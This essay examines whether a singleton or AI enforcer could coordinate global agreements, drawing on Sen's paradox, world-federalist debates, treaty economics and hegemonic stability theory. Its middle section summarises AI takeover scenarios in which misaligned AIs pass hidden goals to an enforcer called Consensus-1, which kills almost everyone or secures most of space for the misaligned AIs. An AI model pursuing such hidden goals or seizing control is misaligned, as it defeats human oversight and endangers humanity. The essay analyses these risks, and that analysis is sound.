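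Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable "as a universal rule" (quoted in Howard Chang, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, 2000). Some critics preferred to weaken liberty, protecting an action only if nobody opposed it. Sen (1971) replied that such a right would be worth very little, because people need rights mostly when someone objects to what they are doing. In *Rights*, Sen (1996) adds that the paradox bears on what "preference" and "unanimity" mean, and on how people form preferences when their lives affect one another.

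Gibbard's reply does little to limit a singleton, since any private decision could become an obligation for it to enforce. Sen's reply would limit it, but only if someone can identify the meddling preferences. People might identify their own, or, as Suzumura suggests, a well-informed umpire could remove such preferences for anyone who wished to be liberal. A singleton would be well placed to act as umpire, but it would then be deciding which of its subjects' wishes counted.

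### Four ways to set a limit

Solving global coordination failures has no obvious limit, so a singleton's designers would have to set one. The simplest is a minimum level of harm that a failure must threaten before the singleton acts. Bostrom takes this approach by confining global governance to failures that would devastate civilisation. A singleton with this limit would ignore minor failures, as well as arms races that only waste money.

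A harm threshold depends on what its designers measure. If they counted distress of every kind, blasphemy against a large enough religion could count as a catastrophe, so deaths and lost income are safer measures. Someone also has to forecast the harm and decide which acts to add together. One car journey does almost nothing to the climate, but a century of journeys might pass the threshold, and so might a century of advertising. If the singleton does its own forecasting, it has a lot of control over its own limit.

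Designers could instead write a list of subjects, such as nuclear weapons, pathogens and the atmosphere. Whoever interprets the list then decides what qualifies, and externalities give the interpreter a reason to read each item broadly. The United States Constitution, for example, lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In 1941 an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, harvested 239 bushels of wheat more than his federal quota allowed, and said that the extra was for use on his own farm. The Supreme Court ruled against him the following year in *Wickard v. Filburn*. It reasoned that if many farmers did the same, they would buy less wheat and affect the national price, a test that almost any activity would pass.

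A list of forbidden subjects is probably more robust than a list of permitted ones. It would name decisions that the singleton may not make even if everyone asks it to, which settles Sen's paradox in favour of the private decision. Some improvements that everyone wants won't happen as a result, though the economist Dennis Mueller suggests in *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) that the losses may be small. He argues that constitutional rights agreed to by all members of a community can lead to a paradox like Sen's, but that this is unlikely if the drafters choose the right actions to protect. Much would therefore depend on the drafters, whose choices could bind people for centuries.

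As another safeguard, the singleton might enforce a bargain only if nearly everyone consented to it. Requiring unanimity among the world's 190 or so states would let any one of them hold out for most of the gains. A 95 per cent rule would prevent that, but it would let the majority put the whole burden on the rest. Those outvoted could be 400 million people if the rule counted people, or both China and India, home to over a third of humanity, if it counted states. Whoever decides how to count the votes would therefore have a great deal of influence over which bargains qualify. Consent also doesn't protect private decisions, because Prude and Lewd both consented.

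The last device is a fixed baseline. The singleton may impose a solution only if it leaves every party better off than at some reference point, such as the day the singleton took power. This guards against a majority that wants to shift burdens onto a minority, but the choice of baseline determines who pays. In the railway example, one train and one field is the best outcome under either law, but the farmer gets $39 if the baseline lets the railway burn crops freely and $161 if it makes the railway pay for the damage. If the baseline moved with events, a country could start building a polluting factory in order to be paid to stop. Fixing the date prevents that, but within a century most of the people affected would have been born after it, and there would be no way to tell what "better off than before" meant for them.

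The most promising limit seems to be a threshold measured in deaths and lost income, combined with a list of forbidden subjects. The threshold would keep the singleton out of small matters, and some large ones would be on the list. Consent and baselines mostly affect how fair a bargain is, so they would be useful additions but poor substitutes. Any of the four would work better if someone other than the singleton applied it. The singleton's builders could also restrict it to enforcing agreements the parties had already made, leaving others to choose the solutions.

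### Minimalists and maximalists

Campaigners for world government, then a large movement, argued over a similar question in the 1940s. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk*, more than half of the American state legislatures passed resolutions between 1941 and 1951 in favour of some form of world federation strong enough to prevent war. By 1949 the main American organisation, United World Federalists, had 720 chapters and nearly 50,000 members. The Harvard Crimson (1955) described it as the best example of a group trying to work through the United Nations towards a limited world government.

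United World Federalists, a minimalist group, wanted a world government that could prevent war and do little else, with every other power reserved to the nations and their peoples. Minimalists expected governments to sign only a narrow mandate, because capitalist and communist countries could both accept one without giving up their economic systems. They believed that an explicit list of powers would keep the world government within its mandate, and that members could amend the list later if they came to trust it with more.

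The maximalists wanted economic justice as well. Their best-known plan came from the Committee to Frame a World Constitution, which Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago, had set up. The committee's 1948 draft proposed a convention with one elected delegate for every million people, or about 2,400 at the time, who would choose a legislative council and a chief executive. It called the new state a "Federal Republic of the World, to which we surrender our arms", according to Inkstick. The republic would also have run a world bank, issued money, regulated trade and migration, and developed the Earth's resources.

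Maximalists predicted that a government limited to security would not stay both limited and peaceful. It would have to defend the existing distribution of wealth and territory, colonies included, against people with good reasons to change it. It would either become a police force for the rich countries, putting down one revolt after another, or have to take on the economic powers its founders had refused to give it.

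*World Peace Through World Law* (1958), by the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, lends some support to the second prediction. It is one of the most careful minimalist plans. Clark and Sohn wanted to rewrite the United Nations Charter so that every nation disarmed completely, under inspection, while a world police force of 200,000 to 600,000 professionals kept the peace. The organisation's powers were to cover only matters directly related to preventing war. Yet even at the drafting stage, Clark and Sohn included a World Development Authority to make grants and interest-free loans to poor countries, because they thought huge differences in wealth endangered peace.

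Development aid in such a plan is a means to peace, so justice is not a function in its own right. Taken strictly, Clark and Sohn's reason would not justify aid to a very poor country that endangered no one, while the Chicago committee's would. But a country that wanted aid would have a strong reason to describe its poverty as a danger, and officials would find it awkward to deny this.

The jurist Hans Kelsen also wanted a world state mainly to preserve peace. Rosenboim's *Law, peace, and world order* treats his critique of the Chicago draft as an important source for his thinking. Kelsen held elsewhere that judgments about justice express subjective values, which reason can't settle. People who will never agree about a just economy might still agree that they don't want to be bombed, and this gives minimalists a better argument than political convenience.

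The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought both sides were mistaken. In *The Illusion of World Government* (1949), he argued that governments can't create a community by decree, and that their authority rests mostly on a community that already exists. Federalists liked to cite the American Constitution, but Niebuhr pointed out that it set out to form a "more perfect" union because the states had already formed one in a war against a common enemy. He knew of no peoples who had united merely because they feared each other. At a meeting of young delegates that Time covered, the economist Beardsley Ruml similarly objected that the moral and psychological basis for world government did not exist, while the lawyer Thomas Finletter urged the delegates to accept a limited world government.

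Niebuhr's argument counts against the minimalists' hope that a short list of powers would make the project easy. A world government that can stop any war must be able to overpower the Soviet Union or the United States, however little else it does, and without a shared community it could do so only by force. A singleton with a decisive strategic advantage would have that force, so the argument is weaker as a prediction that such a government couldn't exist, but if anything stronger as a warning that it would be a tyranny.

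The United Nations Security Council is a partial test of what happens to a mandate for peace, since nobody has ever built the minimalists' government. Its main responsibility is maintaining "international peace and security". In 2014 it determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to both, and called on countries to lift travel restrictions and send medical help. The decision was sensible, since the epidemic could have brought down fragile governments, and nobody seized new powers as a result. But the drafters of the Charter wrote this mandate with invasions in mind, and about seventy years later the Council's members found good reasons to apply it to a disease.

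## Could a singleton enforce agreements without making policy?

A singleton could let states write their own agreements and only enforce those they asked it to. The two neighbours in an arms race, for example, would write their own treaty with a fine for arming, and the singleton would collect the fine. This guarantor model is attractive because it seems to give people the benefits of cooperation without giving anyone else a say in their affairs.

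### Covenants and the sword

Hobbes gave the classic argument for having an enforcer. When two people make a deal and one must perform first, that person has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards. He wrote in *Leviathan* that covenants without the sword are "but words". His sovereign also makes the laws and decides which doctrines people may teach, so he was proposing much more than an enforcer.

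The economist Thomas Schelling considered the problem from the side of the person making the promise. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he counts the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders could not rely on its promise to repay. Schelling also imagines a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears the victim will talk. The victim would gladly promise silence but cannot make the promise believable. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a misdeed, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked.

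The economist James Buchanan gives a gentler example in *The Paradox of “Being Governed”*, a chapter of his book *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, builds an alarm clock because he knows he will be tempted to sleep late. The clock constrains him from outside, but he decides when it rings. A guarantor is supposed to constrain countries in the same way, by holding them to terms they chose themselves.

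Buchanan gives the state two roles. The protective state enforces people's rights, including the contracts they make with one another. The productive state supplies public goods, such as roads, that individuals can't easily buy for themselves. The Fraser Institute (2023), in a guide to Buchanan's work, says that the productive state best embodies his idea of politics as exchange, in which large numbers of people trade collectively for their mutual benefit. The protective state is like a referee, and Buchanan doesn't think it should legislate. A guarantor would be a protective state for the whole world, with no productive state.

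Buchanan saw that the two roles are hard to keep apart. He points out that law is a public good too, and that people don't reliably obey it voluntarily, so even a purely protective state has to make people contribute. He also distinguishes the constitutional contract, which settles who has which rights, from later contracts in which people trade those rights. A referee can enforce the later contracts only if somebody has already settled the rights.

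Restricting a state to protection doesn't necessarily make it safe, because the protective state holds the monopoly on force. The Mercatus Center's *The Protective State* calls an essay on the subject by the economist Christopher Coyne a "distressingly severe challenge" to Buchanan's whole project.

### Machines that keep treaties

An AI system might enforce an agreement more reliably than any government could. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that groups with very different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between them, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. They connect this with the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational states fight wars. One of his three explanations is that states can't commit to keeping a settlement, even one that both sides prefer to fighting.

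*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes how such a handover might work. By 2029, the United States and China each depend on a superintelligent AI and have built highly destructive arsenals. They agree to replace both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, running on hardware that the two older AIs design together. Neither country has to rely on the other's goodwill. If one cheats when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight all of its rival's infrastructure and the 30 per cent of its own that already runs treaty-compliant AI. Hiding data centres is also risky, because a country's own treaty-bound systems would search for them.

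The idea is that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a specification can also align it to a treaty. In the story, however, nobody has managed to align one. The two older AIs have their own goals, which Consensus-1 inherits, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

Even an honest Consensus-1 would have been more than a guarantor, because its official goal of having America, China and everyone else flourish would have given it reason to take a side on nearly every policy. The scenario also mentions an alternative design that would always obey the agreed treaty, which is much closer to the guarantor model.

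The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes an enforcer of roughly this kind, called Consensus-1. Three AIs design it, two of them misaligned and one loyal to the United States. It enforces a public arms-control treaty on AI and a secret deal, known to almost nobody, that divides up space. The misaligned AIs get 50 and 25 per cent of space, and the United States and its allies get the remaining 25. Consensus-1 needs special chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year, so at first the signatories shut down roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. After that, it works well as an "impartial arbiter" and enforces both agreements, including the one that leaves humanity with only a quarter of space.

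*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a less ambitious approach, in which AI agents would carry out a state's instructions except where this would breach a particular treaty. The states wouldn't need a singleton to enforce the treaty, because each state's own agents would refuse to breach it.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies a similar idea to commerce. A client and a provider sign the same formal contract, and a trusted third party runs a checkpoint called an Airlock. Before each action, an AI agent has to give the Airlock a proof that the contract allows it. The Airlock could hold a payment until the provider's agent proves that the work is complete, then release the money whether or not the client still wants to pay. This works even on malicious agents, because the Airlock checks the proof and doesn't need to know the agent's reasoning. The paper concedes that enforcement can't repair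 a badly written agreement.

An inability to commit may not be what usually stops states from cooperating. One commenter on Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* thought that existing technology allows very strong commitments, such as a pact to attack anyone who breaks its terms, but that states seldom make them because they don't know what they want to commit to.

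*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that a treaty against building superintelligence would hardly ever need enforcing if no state wanted to build one as long as it trusted the others not to. Verification should then be enough. That condition is doubtful, since a state that expected to control its superintelligence might want one whatever its rivals did.

### Ten states and a perfect enforcer

An agreement can fail because someone breaks it or because someone never joins. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, notes that a country decides whether to join a treaty once, at the start, but decides whether to comply every day. A guarantor ensures that countries comply with a treaty but does nothing to get them to join it.

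The economist Scott Barrett pioneered the study of treaties that no third party can enforce. His *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) presents two models of such treaties, and in both the treaties do little to improve matters. A similar, simple example shows how much of the problem would remain even with a perfect enforcer.

Suppose ten states can each cut their emissions at a cost of 4.5, and each cut gives each of the ten states a benefit of 1. A state that cuts alone pays 4.5 and gets back 1, so without a treaty nobody cuts. If everyone cuts, each state gets 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, and the total is 55.

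| States that cut | Each state that cuts gets | Each state that doesn't gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 4 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 33 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | – | 55 |

Suppose the states can sign treaties that a guarantor enforces perfectly. According to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, a common assumption in this literature is that treaty members choose whatever is best for them as a group. Four members would not cut because they would lose by it, but five would cut because each would gain 0.5.

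The five-member treaty is stable. If one member had stayed out, the other four would not have cut, and that member would have got 0 instead of 0.5. A sixth state has no reason to join, because it gets 5 by staying out and only 1.5 by signing. The ten states therefore get 27.5 in total, half of what they could have had, even though they have all kept their promises.

The result depends heavily on the cost of each cut. If each cut cost 9.5, a treaty would be worthwhile only with all ten members, and all ten would sign, but they would gain only 5 in total. If each cut cost 1.5, the stable treaty would have two members, and the ten countries would gain 17 in total out of a possible 85. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty, but that what counts as small varies with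 the problem, so that three countries can be too many in one case and 200 few enough in another. Harstad reports that with another common kind of payoff, at most three countries join.

Economists who expect bargaining to solve such problems often assume that everyone will take part in it. Dixit and Olson (1997) argue in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that if agreement is voluntary, people first decide separately whether to take part, and then only those who take part bargain. In their model of a public good, the outcomes ranged from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs could prevent the efficient one.

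The ten states are vulnerable to such costs too. Suppose that taking part in the negotiations costs each state 0.6. Members of the five-state treaty would gain only 0.5 each from the cuts, so none of them would take part, and the total would fall from 27.5 to 0. People may do somewhat better in practice. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory and found that players fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted.

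The states could write a treaty that binds nobody unless all ten sign. A state that stayed out would then get 0 instead of 5.5, so every state has a reason to sign, and full cooperation is possible. The guarantor only has to enforce the treaty as written.

A single holdout can defeat the ten-state treaty. A cold country might welcome a warmer climate and refuse to sign at any price, and the other nine would then get nothing. Another country might refuse as a tactic. Once the treaty has failed, the other nine could gain 4.5 each by signing a new one among themselves, and the holdout would get 9 instead of the 5.5 it would have gained by joining the original treaty. Every state can work this out in advance, so each would like to be the holdout. If enough of them try it, they are back to a treaty with five members.

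The guarantor could prevent this by refusing to enforce any treaty with fewer than ten members. The threat to do nothing would then be believable. But the guarantor would have decided which climate treaties the world may have. If the cold country still refused, everyone else would be worse off because of that decision.

Commitments can also undermine cooperation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments is "dual-use". If the guarantor enforced one-sided vows as well as mutual agreements, states could race to vow never to sign a climate treaty. The first five to vow would get 5 each, and the slowest five would get 0.5 each. A sensible guarantor would probably refuse to enforce such vows, but it would then need a rule for distinguishing them from useful ones, such as a vow never to use nuclear weapons first.

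The most practical remedy may be a penalty for outsiders. At every size above five, a state gains 3.5 by staying out, so any larger penalty would bring in all ten states. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and eventually every country did. Dixit and Olson also outline a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency. But a guarantor is supposed to enforce voluntary agreements, so it would have to decide how much pressure a state can face and still be joining voluntarily.

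### Which agreements to enforce

Hobbes thought fear didn't make a promise any less binding. If a man in the state of nature promises a ransom to save his life, he has to pay it, and a weak prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear has to keep it. By contrast, under modern international law, as set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one side obtained it through the illegal threat or use of force.

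A guarantor would have to choose between these views. If it followed Hobbes, kidnapping would become much more profitable, since victims could make binding promises to pay a ransom and keep silent. If it followed the Vienna Convention, it would have to determine which threats are illegal.

A trade penalty on states that refuse to cut emissions would be a hard case. Countries can usually trade with whom they like, so the penalty might be ordinary bargaining. To a poor country that depends on exports, it would look a lot like extortion, which Neyman wants his night watchman to prevent. In the ten-state example, allowing the penalty leads to 55 and forbidding it leads to 27.5. So the guarantor's view of what counts as coercion would largely determine the world's climate policy.

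The singleton would also have to interpret agreements. Neyman suggests that the night watchman could resolve an unclear case by simulating a panel of people and doing whatever they would agree on. Alternatively, it could look for a fair bargain between the world powers "in proportion to how much power they have", though Neyman thinks this rule would need to be specified better. In its current form, the rule would favour the stronger side in most unclear cases.

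In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a more mechanical approach. When a novel case came up, an institution could start a fresh copy of its original AI, whose values would have had no chance to drift. Several copies, briefed in different ways, could then discuss the answer. This would help keep interpretation constant over centuries, but it wouldn't make the original interpretation right.

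They also mention that a sufficiently conservative institution could prevent difficult cases from arising, in the extreme by halting technological progress. A guarantor that halted progress to avoid exercising judgment would be making a very large policy decision.

Formal contracts like those in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* avoid much of this trouble, but only for terms that a machine can check. A program can prove that it stayed within a budget, but it is much harder to formally define the difference between an army preparing to invade and one on exercise. One of Neyman's commenters raised the further difficulty that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when they could have found some. The commenter also doubted that a machine, however transparent, could be more impartial than the best human judges.

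An agreement can also suit everyone who signs it and be terrible for someone else. Neyman cites the United States Constitution as an encouraging precedent because the states compromised on hard questions, including the slave trade. Their compromise barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and another clause required states to hand back people who had escaped from slavery. Enslaved people had no part in either bargain, and a faithful guarantor would have enforced both.

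Future people can't sign anything either. This is partly why Neyman would have the night watchman ignore early treaties that divide up space, so in this respect it is not a pure guarantor. One commenter thought the rule unnecessary because Spain and Portugal often renegotiated the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the world outside Europe between them in 1494, and nearly everyone else ignored it. That argument is reasonable for a world without a guarantor, where bad treaties often lapse because nobody can enforce them, but a perfect guarantor would enforce those treaties too.

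A singleton that enforces agreements would need a rule about how long they can last, and a good rule is hard to find. In Harstad's climate models, long agreements encourage countries to invest in clean energy, but nobody knows what the emission limits ought to be several decades from now. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting. The singleton could follow this approach by letting a later vote cancel any agreement, but that would make every promise a little less credible.

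### What happens without a deal

Even when an agreement is voluntary, clear and harmless to outsiders, its terms depend on what each side could do if they didn't agree. This is why Neyman's commenter thought that if war were banned, whatever replaced it as the last resort would be important.

Suppose countries A and B both claim an oil field worth 100. If they fought over it, A would have a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the war would cost each side 20. A can therefore expect 50 from fighting and B can expect 10. A peaceful deal saves the 40 that the war would cost, and if they divide the saving equally, A gets 70 and B gets 30.

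Now suppose a singleton bans war and enforces whatever the two countries agree to, and B happens to occupy the field. If the fallback without an agreement is that everyone keeps what they have, B has no reason to offer anything and keeps all 100. If the fallback is that nobody may drill until both consent, each gets 50. The singleton hasn't dictated terms in either case, but its choice of fallback shifts half the field's value from one country to the other.

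Country A would do worse under either rule than under the threat of war, so it might refuse to let anyone build the singleton. Buchanan's theory has the same difficulty, because his social contract begins with an agreement to disarm between parties who have unequal resources and abilities. According to an article on Econlib, people who are better at predation than production might have to be bought off before they consent. Neyman's commenter thought a compromise might still be possible if the gains from peace were large enough.

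The second Consensus-1 story shows how much a fallback can distort a bargain. The two misaligned AIs would probably lose an all-out war, but they ask for more than their strength justifies. They get three quarters of space because the American AI is risk-averse and hates the death and destruction a war would cause. Consensus-1 then enforces this division long after the threat of war has gone.

Countries would also change their behaviour if they expected a bargain. Harstad explains that a country that has already invested in renewable energy can limit its emissions cheaply, so it tends to get a smaller allowance in negotiations than countries that invested less. Countries that foresee this invest less before the talks. As a result, a short-term agreement can leave everyone worse off than no agreement, even if every country signs it freely and keeps to it.

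### Is enforcement separate from coordination?

Enforcement succeeds if people keep the agreements they have made, even if a better agreement was available. In the ten-state example, a guarantor can enforce the five-member treaty perfectly while coordination still fails, because all ten states would prefer full cooperation. Even the five outsiders, who get 5 each under the treaty, would get 5.5 if everyone cooperated.

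Coordination can also succeed when enforcement fails. Suppose one of the five members stops paying into a fund the treaty set up, and nobody makes it pay. Meanwhile, clean energy becomes so cheap that cutting emissions costs a state less than 1, so all ten states cut for their own benefit. Enforcement and coordination are therefore distinct functions.

There is also a good reason to authorise enforcement without policymaking. To achieve full cooperation every time, a singleton would sometimes have to make a state join a treaty it had refused to sign. Many people would reject a world body with that power but might accept one that could only enforce agreements states had made.

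The singleton doesn't have to make the decisions about coercion, third parties and fallbacks itself. The founders could write some of them into its mandate, and a court could make the rest, with the singleton enforcing only agreements the court had approved. The singleton would then make very little policy, but the court would make a great deal, and states would probably fight over its membership as hard as they now fight over treaties.

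## What have dominant states had to supply, and could those tasks be separated?

No singleton has ever existed, but Britain dominated the world economy for much of the nineteenth century, and the United States did so after 1945. According to hegemonic stability theory, an open and orderly world economy needs a dominant state, or hegemon, to sustain it. The tasks those two states performed are the closest thing to a historical test of a singleton's coordination function.

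The theory came mainly from Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had helped plan the Marshall Plan. According to Cohen's *A Really Big Question* (2008), Kindleberger saw economic stability as a public good. Countries benefit from it whether or not they help provide it, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Most countries will therefore leave others to provide it, like the outsiders in the ten-state climate example. Kindleberger concluded in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973) that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

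### Three tasks, or five, or seven

The economists Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, quote his original list. He argued that the Depression was so deep because Britain was no longer able, and the United States was not yet willing, to do three things:

- keep a relatively open market for "distress goods", which producers have to sell at almost any price because their usual buyers have gone;
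- lend long-term against the business cycle, so that more money flows abroad when times are bad;
- discount in a crisis, which means paying cash at once for loans and bills that nobody else will buy during a panic.

By 1981, Kindleberger had added two more tasks, managing exchange rates to some degree and coordinating countries' monetary policies. Gilpin (1987), in *The Political Economy of International Relations*, quotes him as saying that floating currencies and integrated capital markets made these necessary. The revised edition of Kindleberger's book (1986) lists five tasks, which MDWiki's *Charles P. Kindleberger* sets out. In that list, coordination covers macroeconomic policy in general, including taxes and public spending as well as interest rates.

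Other writers count these tasks differently. Webb and Krasner's *Hegemonic stability theory* (1989) lists seven for the hegemon: organising trade liberalisation, keeping its own market open in recessions, supplying the international currency, providing cash in crises, managing exchange rates, supplying investment capital and encouraging development in poorer regions. Gilpin adds stopping free riders and preventing states with monopolies from exploiting others.

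Some of these differences are only in wording. "Providing cash in crises" and "discounting in a crisis" are the same task, because no country could succeed at one and fail at the other. Kindleberger's original three tasks are distinct by the same test. A country could buy everyone's surplus wheat and lend nothing. It could also finance foreign railways for decades but refuse to lend in a crisis, or do the reverse.

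These tasks can still all serve one end. If success means avoiding a world depression, Kindleberger's list contains one function and three or five means of performing it. Whether those means are necessary depends on how economies work, and has to be judged from the historical evidence.

### The Depression as evidence

Kindleberger illustrated the collapse of trade with a spiderweb chart, in which the line for monthly world imports spirals towards the centre. In January 1929, 75 countries imported about $3.0 billion worth of goods. In the next four Januaries, they imported $2.7 billion, $1.8 billion, $1.2 billion and $1.0 billion. The value of trade had fallen by two thirds, but much of this was due to falling prices, and the volume fell by about a quarter or a third.

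The United States failed at all three tasks. American lending abroad dropped sharply from the middle of 1928, as investors put their money into the New York stock market. In 1930, Congress raised tariffs. In May 1931, Austria's largest bank, the Creditanstalt, revealed enormous losses. Foreign central banks lent Austria about $14 million, which ran out within days. The panic spread to Berlin, then to London and New York.

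This fits Kindleberger's account, but everything failed at once, so it's hard to tell which task mattered most. A lack of crisis lending can't explain the early part of the collapse, because trade had already fallen by a third between January 1930 and January 1931, before the Austrian crisis.

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz instead blamed the Depression on American monetary policy, an explanation Kindleberger thought too narrow. If they were right, the United States might have prevented most of the damage by managing its own banks better, without leading other countries. In *The 1930s and the 1980s*, Kindleberger (1988) also allowed that the world may have recovered better after the Second World War than after the First because economists had learned more in the meantime.

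The Depression illustrates a problem with limiting a singleton by a threshold of harm. It fell well short of Bostrom's "civilisational devastation", so a singleton that acted only above that threshold would not have responded to it. But the slump helped to bring the Nazis to power, and the war that followed killed tens of millions. Such a singleton would have had a reason to rescue an Austrian bank in 1931 only if it had foreseen these consequences.

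### Order in the hegemon's own interest

Kindleberger's hegemon is generous, since it bears more than its share of the costs, while Gilpin's acts in its own interest. A hegemon profits from issuing the currency other countries use, and it can threaten to cut off their trade, finance or technology. Gilpin also mentions international security as a possible third public good, alongside open trade and a stable currency, but calls it more debatable. One reason to doubt that security is a public good is that an alliance can refuse to defend a country.

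Gilpin argues that dominance isn't enough for a liberal economy. The hegemon must also want one, and the other major powers must share an interest in it, because the hegemon can encourage but not compel them. He gives the Soviet bloc as an example of dominance without a commitment to a liberal economy.

Webb and Krasner explain how the two versions predict different outcomes. Suppose a trade agreement would make one country richer by 5 and its neighbour richer by 10. If countries care only about their own gains, both sign. If the first country fears that its neighbour will spend the money on an army, it may refuse. A hegemon can sign more readily because it is so far ahead that its partners' larger gains don't threaten it.

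In the security version, free trade is partly a means to security. After the war, the United States let Western Europe and Japan keep many of their trade barriers in order to hold them within the American sphere of influence. If open trade had been a function in its own right, Washington should have pressed harder for it. Instead, it seems to have given up some open trade for the sake of security.

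### Could a group of states do the same?

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes a "benevolent" and a "coercive" strand in the theory and argues that both assume states can't act collectively. But a group of states can provide a public good if it is small enough for each member to make its contribution conditional on what the others do, an idea Cohen traces to the economists Mancur Olson and Thomas Schelling. Snidal therefore calls the theory a "special case".

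His argument is theoretical, and the ten-state climate example, in which five states could profitably sign a treaty, illustrates it. Suppose those five merge into one country. Each cut in emissions now brings that country 5, which is more than the 4.5 it costs, so it makes all five of its cuts without a treaty. The other states still do nothing, and the total gain is 27.5, the same as under the treaty. The dominant country, however, doesn't have to negotiate or worry that a member will leave.

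If one region of the merged country becomes independent, each cut brings the remaining country only 4, so it stops cutting altogether. But the two countries could sign a treaty and restore the original result. So cooperation can still be possible after a hegemon declines and stops leading.

Robert Keohane, the political scientist who named the theory, argued that international institutions could survive the hegemon that founded them. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, explained the rise and fall of such arrangements by governments' rational calculations. His book *After Hegemony* (1984) adds that institutions make it easier to reach agreements and to see who is cheating. One of his cases is the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up in 1974. It is fairly weak evidence for his argument, because the agency did little to calm the oil market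 in 1979 and did somewhat better the following year, after Iraq invaded Iran.

Kindleberger partly agreed. Gilpin quotes his remark that arrangements like these are easier to maintain than to create, and that it took eighty years to get the World Health Organization working although every country gains from controlling disease. Gilpin concedes that the critics have a point about small groups, but replies that cooperation gets harder as the number of states grows, and that conflict has been the norm without a dominant liberal power.

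The euro crisis provided another test. In June 2012, Eichengreen and DeLong compared Europe's situation with that of 1931. Germany wouldn't lead, and the European Central Bank believed its mandate allowed it only to control inflation. In July, the bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and Spain's and Italy's borrowing costs soon fell. An institution with no army and no control over tariffs had done the crisis lender's job, largely through a promise. But this might not have worked if Germany's government hadn't accepted the plan.

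### How well the theory has held up

Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) applied a version of the theory to six periods between 1820 and the 1970s. According to Cohen, that version explained only half of them.

Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, compared the gold standard before 1914, the interwar system, and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, which lasted until the early 1970s. He found that dominance may have helped at times, but negotiation between countries was central even when one dominated. In the Baring crisis of 1890, for example, the Bank of England had to borrow gold from the Bank of France.

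Eichengreen also used a simple game to question whether a hegemon would enforce the rules. In the game, two countries have a fixed exchange rate. A country that devalues makes its exports cheaper and wins sales worth 6 from the other. Each devaluation also disrupts trade, causing a loss of 10 that the countries share in proportion to their size.

If the countries are equally large, each bears 5. A country that devalued would gain 1, but the other would then devalue for the same reason, and both would end up losing 10. Since both can foresee this, neither devalues.

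Suppose that one country has 80 per cent of the world economy. The small country would lose 2 and gain 6 by devaluing, so it devalues. The large country could recover the 6 by devaluing too, but it would lose another 8, so it tolerates the cheating. In this model, a hegemon follows the rules but doesn't punish others for breaking them.

The theory's predictions for the 1970s and 1980s were also wrong. Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner expected the world economy to become less open as American power declined. Webb and Krasner found that world trade kept growing faster than output, and that international bank credit grew from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985. Exchange rates and oil prices did become less stable.

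One defence of the theory is that the United States never stopped being a hegemon. Its share of the combined output of the rich market economies was 40 per cent in both 1970 and 1986. Another is that a hegemon's arrangements take a long time to decay. Either may be true, but the theory is very hard to refute if its defenders can explain continued openness by continued dominance or by a delay of unknown length. Gilpin admits that two hegemonic systems are too few to prove or disprove the theory.

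### What the United States dropped and what it kept

Even if a hegemon isn't necessary, the American record shows whether one country can stop doing some of the tasks and continue with others.

In the early 1970s, the United States gave up stabilising exchange rates without giving up the other tasks. Under the Bretton Woods system, foreign governments could exchange their dollars for American gold at $35 an ounce. The more dollars the United States supplied to the world, the more gold they could claim, and the American share of the world's monetary reserves fell from 50 per cent in 1950 to 16 per cent in 1970. President Nixon ended the exchange in August 1971, and by 1973 the major currencies were floating. But the American market stayed mostly open, and the United States provided emergency loans in the early 1980s, when large debtors such as Mexico couldn't pay.

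The two tasks weren't completely separated. Nixon put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports the same day he ended the gold exchange. He lifted it four months later, after other countries had agreed to raise the value of their currencies. Because one government performed both tasks, it could withhold one to get its way on the other.

Long-term lending declined more gradually. In 1960, the United States supplied 59 per cent of rich market economies' foreign direct investment and received 4 per cent of the direct investment that flowed into them. By 1986 it supplied 31 per cent and received 51 per cent. It had become the world's largest debtor while remaining the largest importer.

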